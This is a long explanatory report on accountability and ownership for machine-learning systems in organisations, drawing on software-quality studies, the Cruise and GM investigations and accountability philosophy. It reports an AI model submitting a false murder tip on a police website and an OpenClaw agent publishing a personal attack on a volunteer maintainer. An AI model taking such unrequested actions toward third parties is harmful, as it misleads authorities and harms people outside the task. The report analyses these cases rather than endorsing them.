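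These examples show how the mechanism works, but not how often it causes harm. Investigators study boundaries after an accident and rarely count the handovers that went well. To test Leplat's claim that accidents are most likely at boundaries, researchers would need to know how much work takes place there.

### What a delay costs

Suppose the invented manufacturer also has a busier line that makes 20,000 parts a day, of which 2%, or 400, are defective. The model misses 5% of the defective parts, so 20 slip through daily. A camera update then changes the images slightly, and the model starts to miss 20%, or 80 a day. The extra number of defective parts that leave the factory is:

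20,000 parts × 0.02 defective × 0.15 rise in the miss rate × days until someone stops it = 60 × days

The same fault in the same model lets through 900 extra defective parts if the company finds and reverses the problem after 15 days, but 60 if it does so after one day.

Someone could realistically find the problem after one day here. Suppose the model also rejects 100 good parts a day, so total rejections fall from 480 to 420. Chance alone would move the daily total by about 22 (the square root of 480), and the drop is nearly three times that. Anyone who looked at the daily count would have good reason to investigate. In the earlier example of the ageing lamp, the drop was too small to see in one day's figures, so an owner with a duty to look would also have needed better data.

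A clear owner would shorten the delay but not eliminate it. Suppose the 15 days consist of five days before anyone notices the problem, seven days of messages between departments about who can act, and three days to restore the old camera software. Settling who can act would save the seven days and prevent 420 of the 900 extra defects. Making someone responsible for checking the count every morning could cut the first five days to one and prevent another 240. During the three days of technical work, 180 defective parts would still get through.

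Clear ownership could also prevent the fault. If the sensor department had to tell the model's owner before each camera update, the data scientists could test the model on new images first. That would save all 900 parts, but only if somebody knew that a camera update might affect the model.

### Ownership and failures in ordinary software

Researchers can measure some effects of unclear ownership in ordinary software because companies record who changed each piece of code and which pieces later failed. The best-known studies come from Microsoft.

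Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, studied the 3,404 program files that made up Windows Vista. For each file, they calculated eight measures of the organisation behind it, including how many engineers had changed the file, how many of those had since left the company, and the rank of the lowest-level manager whose staff had made at least three quarters of the changes. If that manager was near the top, the work was spread across distant parts of the company.

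The researchers used these measures to predict which files would be prone to failure after release, and compared these predictions with those from more conventional measures. Precision is the share of flagged files that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone files that the method flagged.

| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
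| Amount of change to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between files | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code that tests covered | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Faults found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

Facts about the organisation predicted failures better than facts about the code. However, this result concerns one product at one company, and it combines eight measures, only some of which have much to do with ownership.

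Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011) studied ownership more directly in *Don't Touch My Code!*, using data from Windows Vista and Windows 7. They defined a component's ownership as the share of changes made by its most active contributor, and counted anyone who had made less than 5% of the changes as a minor contributor. Components with many minor contributors had more failures before and after release. Components with a dominant contributor had fewer, though this effect was smaller. Both patterns remained after they controlled for the component's size, complexity and how much it had changed.

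Many of the minor contributors worked mainly on a related component. They had changed another component that their own work relied on, and they probably knew that component less well than its regular developers did.

Later studies disagree about how far this applies. Foucault, Falleri and Blanc (2014), in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, repeated the analysis on seven open-source Java projects. Depending on the measure, they found a significant link between ownership and faults in fewer than half of the projects or in none, and module size predicted faults much better. They suggest the results differ because a few very active developers do most of the work in such projects. If nearly every module has a dominant contributor, ownership varies too little to explain much of the difference in faults.

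*Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015) confirmed the link between ownership and quality in a later study of four Microsoft products, using smaller units of code. For individual files, its ownership measures had a median precision of 74% but a recall of 38%, so they missed most of the files that contained a bug. Unclear ownership is a useful warning sign in these products, but many bugs occur in files that appear to have a clear owner.

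Staff turnover may be just as relevant to a matrix company, where data scientists leave when a project closes. Mockus (2010), in *Organizational Volatility and its Effects on Software Defects*, found that customers of a large software project were more likely to report defects in code from groups that had recently lost people.

### Why the link may not be causal

Difficult components may attract many contributors and also fail more often. Suppose difficult components fail 40% of the time and simple ones 10%, regardless of who owns or works on them. Of 100 components with many contributors, 80 are difficult, so 34 fail (32 difficult and two simple). Of 100 components with few contributors, only 20 are difficult, so 16 fail. The components with many contributors fail more than twice as often, but reducing the number of contributors would not prevent any failures.

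Bird and colleagues adjusted for size, complexity and amount of change, which deals with part of this problem. But these are imperfect measures of difficulty. A short piece of code that controls the timing of other programs can be much harder to get right than a long one that draws menus.

Failures could also be a cause of high contributor counts rather than a result, because managers may send extra engineers to repair a component that keeps failing. This is less of a concern when researchers use changes made before release to predict failures after it, but a component that had problems before release often still has them afterward.

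The results are also hard to apply to unclear ownership because the studies measured who edited the code, not who was accountable for it or had the authority to act. An engineer who made 90% of the changes may have no power to delay a release, and the manager who has that power may never have edited the code. Counting edits also leaves out reviewers. In *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality in the Scope of Modern Code Review* (2016), Thongtanunam and colleagues found that many contributors to a module had reviewed other people's changes but written none of the code themselves.

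The measures fit ML-enabled systems even less well. The camera update on the inspection line would not appear in the model's code history, because nobody edited the code. A study of ML would also have to record changes to data and equipment, and who was responsible for responding to them. The software studies make it plausible that scattered work harms reliability, but they cannot show how much a company would gain by naming an owner.

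### Cruise after the collision of October 2023

Investigations of individual failures can show how one event led to another, but not how common such failures are. The most detailed one involving ML concerns Cruise, a self-driving taxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM).

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved forward about 20 feet with her underneath. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise had informed the authorities. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

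Exponent traced the dragging to the taxi's software, which had largely lost track of the pedestrian just before the collision and misclassified it as a side impact. The taxi then pulled over out of traffic, as programmed. Exponent did not review Cruise's wider safety systems or culture, and Quinn Emanuel left vehicle safety to engineering experts, so neither investigation provides evidence that unclear ownership caused the injury.

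Quinn Emanuel did blame part of what happened next on a lack of ownership. The firm concluded that there was "no captain of the ship" because no person or team had taken responsibility for giving the authorities a complete and coordinated account.

A Cruise engineer posted a message about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning in a chat channel with 77 employees, and more than 100 employees had learned of it before that day's meetings with officials. But the chief legal officer and the vice president for global government affairs went into briefings without knowing about it. Cruise staff planned to play the full video and wait for questions. In several meetings, poor internet connections disrupted the video and nobody mentioned the dragging. Different employees attended different meetings, and senior leaders never brought them together afterwards to compare what each agency had learned.

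This resembles the focus-group incidents in which one team had evidence that another needed. At Cruise, however, the two groups shared chat channels and many meetings. That was evidently not enough, because somebody also needed to make sure the authorities understood what had happened.

Cruise's written reports to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, went wrong even though the company had assigned the work clearly. A paralegal had primary responsibility for the reports, which were due one, ten and 30 days after the accident. He did not know about the dragging when he drafted the first report, and the two senior employees who had to approve the draft did not add this information.

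Before the second report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any updates on the incident, and about the pedestrian in particular. One replied, "Unfortunately no." The colleague meant only that he had no news of her condition, but the paralegal took it as an answer to both questions. He checked the company's incident database, saw no updates, and reported that nothing had changed. Cruise's procedure did not require anyone to review that decision. The third report did mention the dragging, after GM had urged the chief legal officer to look into it.

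The paralegal was responsible for the reports, so a table of duties would have shown no gap, but he lacked the information and supervision he needed to get them right. Cruise also had a written plan for serious incidents that assigned roles, but at least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff had abandoned it because it took too much manual work.

The decision to keep the taxis on the road had clear owners. The day after the accident, engineering and safety staff asked whether to stop the fleet until they could improve the software. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify stopping it. About a month later, Cruise recalled all 950 of its automated driving systems because of the fault. If the fault had injured someone else in the meantime, the cause would have been a decision by people with full authority to make it, rather than unclear ownership.

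Quinn Emanuel named several other causes of the poor disclosure, including mistakes of judgement, a hostile attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of the company's obligations to them, but did not try to estimate how much each contributed. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. It worked for both Cruise and GM. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the firm's report described Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not cover GM's.

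California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless vehicles on 24 October 2023, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise later cut 24% of its staff. Regulators also lost time, because they could not properly judge whether the taxis were safe without knowing about the dragging.

### General Motors' ignition switch

A decade earlier, GM had a much deadlier failure that did not involve ML but shows how long a known fault can go unfixed in a large company. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models turned too easily from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. This stalled the engine, cut the power steering and power brakes, and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* reports 2.6 million affected cars and at least 13 deaths.

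GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long, and his team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes his finding that the switch had "passed through an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not establish who had made the decisions. He also wrote that "no single person owned any decision," as quoted by the socialist news site WSWS (2014).

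Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, repeated another of Valukas's conclusions in a speech to her staff, published by Pro Rhetoric as *A Fundamental Failure*. She said that everyone who worked on the problem was responsible for fixing it, but nobody took responsibility. Valukas also described the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan, then leaves and does nothing.

One of the committees existed partly to deal with boundaries between departments. It included engineers from across the vehicle, who were supposed to recognise when a problem in one part affected another (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). In March 2005, the committee received a presentation with two possible "Best Solutions", neither of which involved improving the switch. Bringing the departments together did not reveal the connection between the stalls and the airbags,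 because the engineers investigating the stalls did not know about it.

GM's timeline, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014), records an earlier report, from October 2004, that the key might turn while the car was moving. GM closed the report without action, saying the part met requirements. Valukas later found that the switch was far below GM's specification.

Unclear ownership explains only part of this history. Valukas (2014) told the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that a single engineer had approved the substandard switch. In 2006, the same engineer approved a stronger one without changing the part number, so investigators could not understand why crash data differed so much between older and newer cars with apparently identical switches. The engineer also wrongly told safety engineers that he had never changed the switch. An expert working for a plaintiff's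 lawyer discovered the change in 2013 by taking the switches apart, and GM then took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

The decision to approve the switch therefore had an identifiable owner, but nobody checked that decision. The equivalent in an ML-enabled system would be a data scientist replacing a model but keeping the old version number. Anyone who later looked for a change that might explain the new errors would find none.

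GM's engineers also did not know that the stalls were a safety defect. Because they saw the stalls as an inconvenience, the committees debated whether each repair was worth its cost. A single owner with the same beliefs might have refused the repair too, and more quickly. But a single owner would have been easier to find when reports of deaths began to arrive, and the company could have asked that person to reconsider.

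The Center for Auto Safety disputed Valukas's explanation in its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014), accusing him of building a corporate defence against criminal charges and leaving out evidence that top managers had regarded engine stalling as a safety defect. If the Center is right, the main cause was that people with authority knew of the danger and did not act. A company may prefer to blame its committees because that spreads the fault among many people, so outsiders should be cautious about any internal investigation that finds nobody was in charge.

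### The false police tip

A long delay reveals little by itself, as a recent case involving Anthropic shows. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic warned the police on 7 October, 81 days later.

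The tip did little damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and describes the known effects of all these cases as minimal.

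Fortune's account doesn't explain the delay. It may be that nobody at Anthropic had the job of watching what the model did on other people's websites. But staff may also have looked for such behaviour and missed it, or found it early and taken weeks to investigate and decide whom to tell.

Anthropic's search for the hacking incidents shows that such events can be hard to find even when people are looking. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of model activity but left out some that should have been included. In August, staff found an incident from January among the missing records. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automatic first stage selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine more closely.

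To judge whether ownership played a part in the 81 days, an investigator would need to know when the false tip first appeared in a record someone was supposed to check, when a person first saw it, and when someone with the authority to contact the police found out. A long delay before anyone saw the tip would suggest weak monitoring, which could have technical causes. A long delay in getting the tip from the person who saw it to someone who could report it would be much better evidence of unclear ownership.

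## Who can be held accountable when many people contributed?

When many people contributed to a failure, outsiders can usually hold the company accountable, and often several individuals for their own part. The total harm can be far greater than any one person's fault, and philosophers disagree about who should answer for the difference. Some recent writers on AI argue that in certain arrangements nobody can answer for it. Their arguments are weaker inside a single company, because managers can change who answers for what, though this does little for failures that have already happened.

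### An actor and a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may face consequences. A forum can be a single person, such as a superior, or a body, such as a court. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but the definition also fits companies.

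Take a data scientist on loan to the invented inspection line. A customer returns cracked parts, and somebody wants to know why her model let them through. In a weak matrix, her two bosses might compare like this:

| Part of the definition | Department head | Project leader |
|---|---|---|
| Her obligation to explain | Formal, at her yearly review | Customary, and only while the project lasts |
| Ability to question her | Understands the statistics but rarely visits the line | Knows the line but perhaps not the statistics |
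| Standard of judgement | Is the method sound? | Did it arrive on time and within budget? |
| Possible consequences | Pay, promotion, the next assignment | A complaint to the department head |

An actor who answers to several forums faces different criteria from each, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. In a matrix company, a data scientist with two bosses could satisfy both even if neither has asked whether the model still works.

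People can still be accountable to a project leader in a weak position. Bovens requires only that consequences are possible, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can expose bad administration but rely on parliament to pressure the minister. A project leader can likewise report poor work to the department head, if the department head will listen.

A dashboard that anyone can open does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability, because nobody in particular has to ask about the figures or explain them. He treats such transparency as a condition for accountability, not a form of it. He also distinguishes accountability from control, which includes giving orders in advance.

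When the project closes, the leader loses the role that allowed them to ask questions, and the department head may never have asked about missed defects. The company still knows exactly who built the model, but it has no forum to hold them accountable. Naming an owner would not be enough unless the company also decided whom that owner must answer to.

### The problem of many hands

A forum can also face too many actors. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this as the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible.

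Bovens adds that the people involved keep changing. They join a committee, follow what they take to be its rules, contribute some ideas and leave before anyone knows whether the ideas worked. The organisation's conduct then results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Data scientists who move on when a project closes fit this description well.

Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with the problem:

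- **Corporate:** It treats the organisation as a single actor, which avoids having to work out who did what.
- **Hierarchical:** It starts with the person at the top, who takes the blame in public and then questions subordinates in private.
- **Collective:** It picks any member and makes that person answer for everything. This is quick but usually unfair, and suits only small groups of equals, such as a cabinet.
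- **Individual:** It judges each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers this the fairest approach, but somebody has to establish what each person contributed.

The hierarchical approach is harder to apply in a matrix, because questions have to pass down a chain of command and a matrix has two chains. Each of the data scientist's bosses can say that the other was supervising the work in question.

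Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that investigators can take the individual approach much further than they usually do. He asks whether a person's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion, either of which can be an excuse.

Suppose a technician fits brighter lamps on the inspection line, and the model misses cracks for three weeks before anyone notices. The technician helped cause this but had no reason to know that a model depended on the lamps. The data scientist knew but left without telling anyone. A software engineer saw the number of rejected parts fall and did not ask why. A manager closed the project without arranging for anyone to monitor the model.

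All four pass the causal test, but their excuses differ in strength. The technician's ignorance was reasonable. The manager also did not know about the lamps, but Thompson holds executives responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if they did not foresee the specific one. Equipment changes in every factory, so the manager has a weaker excuse than the technician, despite being further from the event.

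Thompson rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If the excuse worked for one person, it would work for everyone, and nobody would be responsible. If a release needs one signature and two managers sign, neither signature is necessary, but Thompson counts both as causes because each would have been necessary without the other.

He also distrusts the claim "I had no choice", because people who make it usually did have choices, though unpleasant ones. A data scientist with only one day for her handover could not have documented the whole model, but she could have written two lines about the lamps.

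Even a careful investigation of this kind can find harm that individual faults don't fully account for. Forgetting to write two lines is a small fault, even if a cracked part later kills somebody. Thompson accepts that the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of its members' faults. He therefore turns to the design of the organisation, and holds people responsible for the harm that follows if they knew a process was flawed, had the power to change it and did nothing.

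The designers may also be numerous, or have left long ago. Thompson proposes appointing particular people to oversee the organisation's structure from now on, so that everyone knows whom to blame if a known flaw persists. These overseers should be independent and well informed, but the two requirements conflict because overseers learn most from colleagues they have known for years. Thompson also admits the irony of adding more people to solve a problem of many hands.

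An inquiry that looks only at structure also has a drawback. The commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks chose not to assign individual blame. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of culprits "would have blown the commission apart". Thompson finds the decision understandable but thinks it made the report less useful as a guide for later officials. An internal inquiry in a matrix company could face the same pressure to avoid blaming individuals, since it needs the cooperation of the departments it might criticise.

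### Four barriers in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it easier for harm to occur without anyone answering for it. She identified four barriers to accountability, including many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates the barriers for machine learning. The last column applies them to the inspection line.

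| Barrier | In ordinary software | In machine learning | What someone at the factory might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Different groups write different parts, which also depend on hardware and other firms' software | Outsiders may also have supplied the data or a ready-trained model | "Our part worked" |
| "Bugs" | People accept errors as a natural hazard of programming | People accept wrong classifications as a natural result of statistics | "No model catches every crack" |
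| The computer as scapegoat | People blame a machine, which cannot bear moral blame | People blame chance or a known error rate | "The model is within its limits" |
| Ownership without liability | Firms claim property rights but disclaim liability for harm | Firms also keep models secret from auditors or blame the user | "The licence excludes damages" |

In the fourth barrier, "ownership" means legal property, not accountability for a system.

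The second and third barriers can together give developers an excuse whether or not a model performs as promised. Cooper and colleagues imagine a model that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its developers should expect about 60 errors in 1,000 cases. If it makes 60, they can say that it is performing as promised, so no single missed tumour needs an explanation. If it makes 90, they can call the extra 30 a bug.

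It is better to ask who decided that 94% was good enough, because that person can be asked to justify the choice, even though nobody chose which patients the model would fail. The factory would have trouble answering, because setting the acceptable miss rate on the inspection line was one of the tasks that fell to no group.

Developers may also use chance as an excuse for a missed tumour, because changing only the order of the training examples can alter how well a model detects tumours. But they decided how many versions to train, how to compare them and which one to use.

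To weaken the barriers to accountability, Cooper and colleagues suggest professional standards of care and checks at each stage of the work instead of a single audit at the end. They also favour strict liability, under which a company must compensate victims even if nobody proves it was at fault. Otherwise, they argue, victims bear the losses from "bad luck".

Their best example of progress is research on fairness. Many computer scientists treated discriminatory results as something developers ought to correct, when they could have dismissed them as bugs or as an inherent feature of statistics. This shows that people can come to expect more of developers, but it is weaker evidence about accountability, because a new training method does not make anyone answer to the people harmed earlier.

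Cooper and colleagues also combine Nissenbaum's approach with Bovens's. People who contributed to harm through faulty conduct are candidates for the role of actor, and the people harmed deserve a place in the forum. In the factory example, a worker injured by a cracked part should be able to demand an explanation, but neither of the data scientist's bosses represents that worker.

### A release that most departments oppose

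It can be hard to hold anyone accountable even with perfect records of who contributed what, because a group can reach a decision that most of its members reject.

Suppose three departments have to decide whether to release a new inspection model. They agree that a release requires both sound data and a sound model. Each trusts its own work more than other people's:

| Department | Are the data sound? | Is the model sound? | Should we release? |
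|---|---|---|---|
| Data platform | Yes | No | No |
| Data science | No | Yes | No |
| Production software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

If the company votes on each condition and releases the model when both pass, it releases a model that two of the three departments oppose releasing. If it votes directly on the release, it holds back the model even though a majority approved each condition. Each department's opinions are consistent, but the majority opinions contradict one another.

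The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), describes three judges deciding whether a defendant should get a retrial. The defendant should get one if the first court used inadmissible evidence or if the confession was forced. One judge finds only the first fault, another finds only the second, and the third finds neither. Two judges therefore favour a retrial, even though the judges reject each ground for it by two to one. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox.

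The paradox isn't necessarily rare. Suppose each department has an 80% chance of accepting each condition, independently of everything else. The chance that it accepts both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that it accepts only the data is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, the same as for only the model. The three departments can hold these three positions in six ways, so the probability of the pattern in the table is 6 × 0.64 × 0.16 × 0.16, or about 10%. Real departments see much of the same evidence and would agree more often, which makes the pattern less likely.

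Suppose the company votes on each condition separately, releases the model, and the data turn out to be bad. The data platform group was wrong about the data, and its vote was necessary for the release, but it opposed releasing the model. The data scientists were right about the data and also opposed the release. The software group wanted the release but had only one vote in three. The data platform and software groups can be held accountable for misjudging the data, but it is harder to say who should be accountable for the release. Thompson's approach suggests whoever chose the voting procedure, especially if that person knew it could produce this result.

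### Is the company itself responsible?

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be responsible in its own right if it faces a moral choice, can form a judgement about the options, and controls which one it takes. A company with a settled procedure for releases can meet all three conditions. The vote above supports their argument, because the company's decision was not simply what most of its members wanted. If outsiders could blame only individuals, each would have a partial excuse, and some of the responsibility would belong to nobody.

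*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit*, a reply to Pettit, grants that companies can bear moral responsibility but argues that no one should assign it to them. The paper claims that doing so achieves nothing useful that other means could not, and that it conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society.

Thompson doubts that the debate over whether a company is a moral agent makes much practical difference. Either way, a court can fine the company, and its individual members will suffer the consequences. He accepts holding companies responsible but objects to holding only companies responsible. This seems the most useful position for a matrix company, because a customer with a cracked part can turn to the company without understanding its organisation chart, and the company can then look for the individuals responsible.

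Of the conditions, a divided company is most likely to fail the one about judgement. The sensor department may know about the lamps and the data scientists may know that the model depends on them, while nobody knows both. If ignorance through negligence does not excuse an executive, it is hard to see why it should excuse a company that never arranged for the two departments to talk.

### Are some arrangements beyond repair?

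Cooper and colleagues concede that some of the barriers may remain despite every effort to remove them. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) go further in *No One to Blame*, arguing that some combinations of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible because nobody in them can explain, submit to judgement and bear consequences.

They analysed 15 publications and 27 interviews with AI professionals from technical, legal and other backgrounds, and identified 20 such conditions. They found 17 of these in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent offered code to a popular software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him. The agent used an identity that passed for human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it.

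The figure of 17 is weak evidence about AI systems in general. Nguyen and colleagues describe OpenClaw as the most autonomous agent with public documentation, and acknowledge that their choice of case may partly explain the result. They also collected the interviews for a broader project, and one researcher coded all of them.

They also limit their claim by placing the conditions on a scale. At one end, existing measures are enough to restore accountability. In the middle, somebody would have to change the arrangements, for example by rewriting liability rules. Accountability is impossible in principle only at the far end, where the sole candidate is an AI system that cannot experience punishment or remorse. Even there, the law can make a human pay or restrict the system's use.

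Nguyen and colleagues place diffusion of responsibility inside an organisation among the easier cases, and suggest allocating duties clearly, combined with tracking. Their statement that no effort can succeed applies only while the arrangement stays as it is, and a company can change it. A company also knows who its people are, unlike the volunteer whom the OpenClaw agent attacked, and its departments share a superior at some level.

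*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines AI products that combine data, models and tools from different firms. The networks of firms behind these products grew with little shared planning, and responsibility is spread among firms that may not know one another. The paper argues that people created these networks and could design them better. But no manager has authority over all the firms, whereas the head of a matrix company can reassign a duty with a memo.

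Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct, but the memo cannot create an owner for last year's failure. If the company kept no records and the people involved have left, there may be no one to answer for that failure.

The new owner may also lack power. Nguyen and colleagues call it "nominal responsibility" when someone is formally responsible but has no authority to intervene. Only six passages in their material concern it, but it describes the project leader in a weak matrix well. Managers may also not want to send the memo, since unclear duties can protect them. Accountability is still possible inside a company, but these obstacles may explain why a problem with a simple remedy persists.

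### When AI agents outpace the people who approve their work

A harder case is when the company has clearly assigned the duty to someone who cannot carry it out. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes this in companies where AI agents write software. The agents propose code changes, automatic checks test each change, and a human reviewer has to approve it before it goes into use.

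Romanchuk and Bondar distinguish authority from capacity. A reviewer has authority if the company recognises their approval as the decision, and capacity if they can work out, in the time available, what a change does and how it might fail. A responsibility vacuum exists when a change goes into use without anyone having both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it.

G is the number of changes that need approval in a given period, and H is the number a reviewer can properly check in that period. If a reviewer has six hours a day and needs 30 minutes per change, H is 12. If the agents produce ten changes a day, the reviewer can understand them all. If they produce 60, the reviewer can either spend six minutes on each or study 12 properly and approve the other 48 unread.

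Romanchuk and Bondar argue that review gets gradually worse as G rises and, beyond some multiple of H, stops working as a basis for decisions. If the reviewer needed at least 20 minutes to learn anything useful about a change, that point would come at 18 changes a day, or 1.5 times H. The reviewer would then rely on substitutes for understanding, such as a green tick from the automatic checks.

In their view, more checks would not solve this and could make it worse. The checks show that a change passes the existing tests, but not that the tests are adequate or that the change does what the company wants. More passed checks would reassure the reviewer without giving them more time to review. Reviewers who get used to reading check results may also lose the habit of reading code, which lowers H.

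After a failure, an investigator would find that everybody had followed the procedure. The reviewer relied on the checks, and some of those checks relied on an agent's own report that its tests had passed. The records would not show whether the reviewer had read the change, because an approval looks the same either way.

Romanchuk and Bondar see three possible responses. The company can limit the agents' output to what people can check, which in this example means giving up 80% of it. It can make someone responsible for a whole batch of changes, or for the system, instead of for each change. Or it can let the system release changes by itself and accept liability as an organisation. They acknowledge that the last option still leaves no one responsible for individual decisions and makes that official.

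Suppose the batch owner studies 12 of the day's 60 changes, chosen at random. If six of the 60 are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is about 75%, so the owner would usually learn within a day or two that something was wrong with the agents' work. But if only one change is faulty, and it is dangerous, the chance of finding it is just 20%. The owner would still have to answer for that change if they missed it.

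Romanchuk and Bondar offer no measurements, so their paper doesn't show how many companies have passed the threshold. Their examples are schematic, and they say the conclusion follows from their assumptions without empirical validation. A stricter standard for what counts as understanding a change also makes H smaller, so the vacuum appears sooner.

A company could hire four more reviewers, which would raise H to 60. Romanchuk and Bondar object that a company can multiply its agents much faster than its staff. That is true, but the company also decides how many agents to run. Reviewers could also skim harmless changes and study risky ones. The paper already excludes changes that are easy to reverse, so this would help only if the company could reliably tell which of the remaining ones were dangerous.

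The most serious objection is that the argument applies only where each change needs its own approval and nobody is responsible for the batch. It shows that individual approval stops working at scale, but not that responsibility disappears. Nobody expects a person to understand and sign each of the inspection model's 10,000 daily decisions, but the factory needs someone to answer for the miss rate and the threshold. Companies could treat a stream of code from AI agents in much the same way.

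Someone can be accountable for a decision without understanding it in detail. In Bovens's hierarchical approach, a minister answers for decisions that civil servants made without the minister's knowledge. By Thompson's standard, a manager who sends 60 changes a day to a reviewer who can check 12 should expect some to be approved unread, and is responsible for setting up the work that way. The reviewer has a better excuse but not a complete one, because they could have reported the overload or refused to sign.

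Romanchuk and Bondar are still right that the paperwork names the wrong person, the reviewer instead of the manager who set the pace. In a matrix, the project leader may set the pace while the department head judges the quality of the reviews, so one boss could fault the reviewer for being slow and the other for being careless. A batch owner would need the authority to slow or stop the agents, even if the project leader objects.

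## Which ways of assigning responsibility work?

Most advice on assigning responsibility for ML-enabled systems is practitioners' opinion. The main interview studies collected suggestions from people who had run into trouble, and did not measure whether companies had fewer failures after following them. The suggestions still show each arrangement's strengths and how it tends to fail. For a matrix company, the best choice is probably to give each system a permanent owner, make written agreements with the departments that supply data or equipment, and reserve a fixed amount of data scientists' time for maintenance.

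### One owner or one team

Naming one owner for each system tells colleagues and customers whom to ask, and makes someone responsible for trade-offs such as missed cracks against the cost of extra inspection. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework based on workshops and interviews with Swedish companies, public agencies and research institutes, including the truck maker Volvo Group. It describes accountability for business results as essential when a company decides whether to put a new model into use. It says a project manager can make that decision with a data scientist's support, so an owner does not have to be a statistician.

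The main drawback of giving a system a single owner is that it depends on one person. Mailach and Siegmund describe developers who choose a technology partly because it will look good on their CVs. When such a developer leaves, the rest of the team may be unable to maintain the project. Something similar can happen when an owner leaves, so each system also needs a deputy who knows it well.

A company can instead give one team all the work from data to monitoring. Many of Mailach and Siegmund's speakers said mixed teams had helped data scientists and software engineers understand each other. The textbook chapter *Interdisciplinary Teams* bases a similar argument on DevOps, a way of working in which the people who write software and those who run it share responsibility for the product. Under DevOps, programmers take on extra work, such as automating tests, and in return see their changes in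 use within minutes instead of weeks.

But data scientists who also have to run the system have less time to improve its model. Each team may also build its own tools. As one of Mailach and Siegmund's speakers put it, "I'm an infrastructure team for my model and so is everyone else." A single team also cannot justify a full-time post for every kind of specialist, such as a privacy lawyer.

Size is another limit. In a group of *n* people, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs may need to talk to each other. If 12 people worked on the inspection line as one team, there would be 66 pairs. Four teams of three that communicate through one representative each would need only 18, three inside each team and six between the representatives. However, a sensor technician's remark about new lamps might then have to pass through two representatives to reach the data scientist who needed it.

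### Separate teams with written agreements

Large companies often cannot put everyone in one team. In *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar and colleagues recommend that teams that work less closely together agree in writing on how much data one will supply to the other and how good it must be. For labelling, their participants suggested precise guidelines, training sessions and a measure of how often two people agree on an example's label.

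Jönsson and colleagues recommend similar promises about how fresh and complete the data will be, each tied to a business result. In one example, data must be less than 24 hours old to cut the time for handling incidents by 15%. The department that supplies the data can then see why a delay matters.

On the inspection line, an agreement might require images no more than an hour old, an average brightness within 5% of a reference image's, and ten working days' notice before anyone changes a lamp. Software can check the images' age and brightness every day, but someone in the sensor department has to remember to give notice.

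An agreement between teams covers only what they anticipated when they wrote it. *Interdisciplinary Teams* notes that teams working on ML can rarely settle the details in advance, because data scientists are still finding out what is possible and keep changing what they need. Some qualities, such as safety and fairness, depend on the whole system, so each team can meet its own commitments and assume that another team is looking after them.

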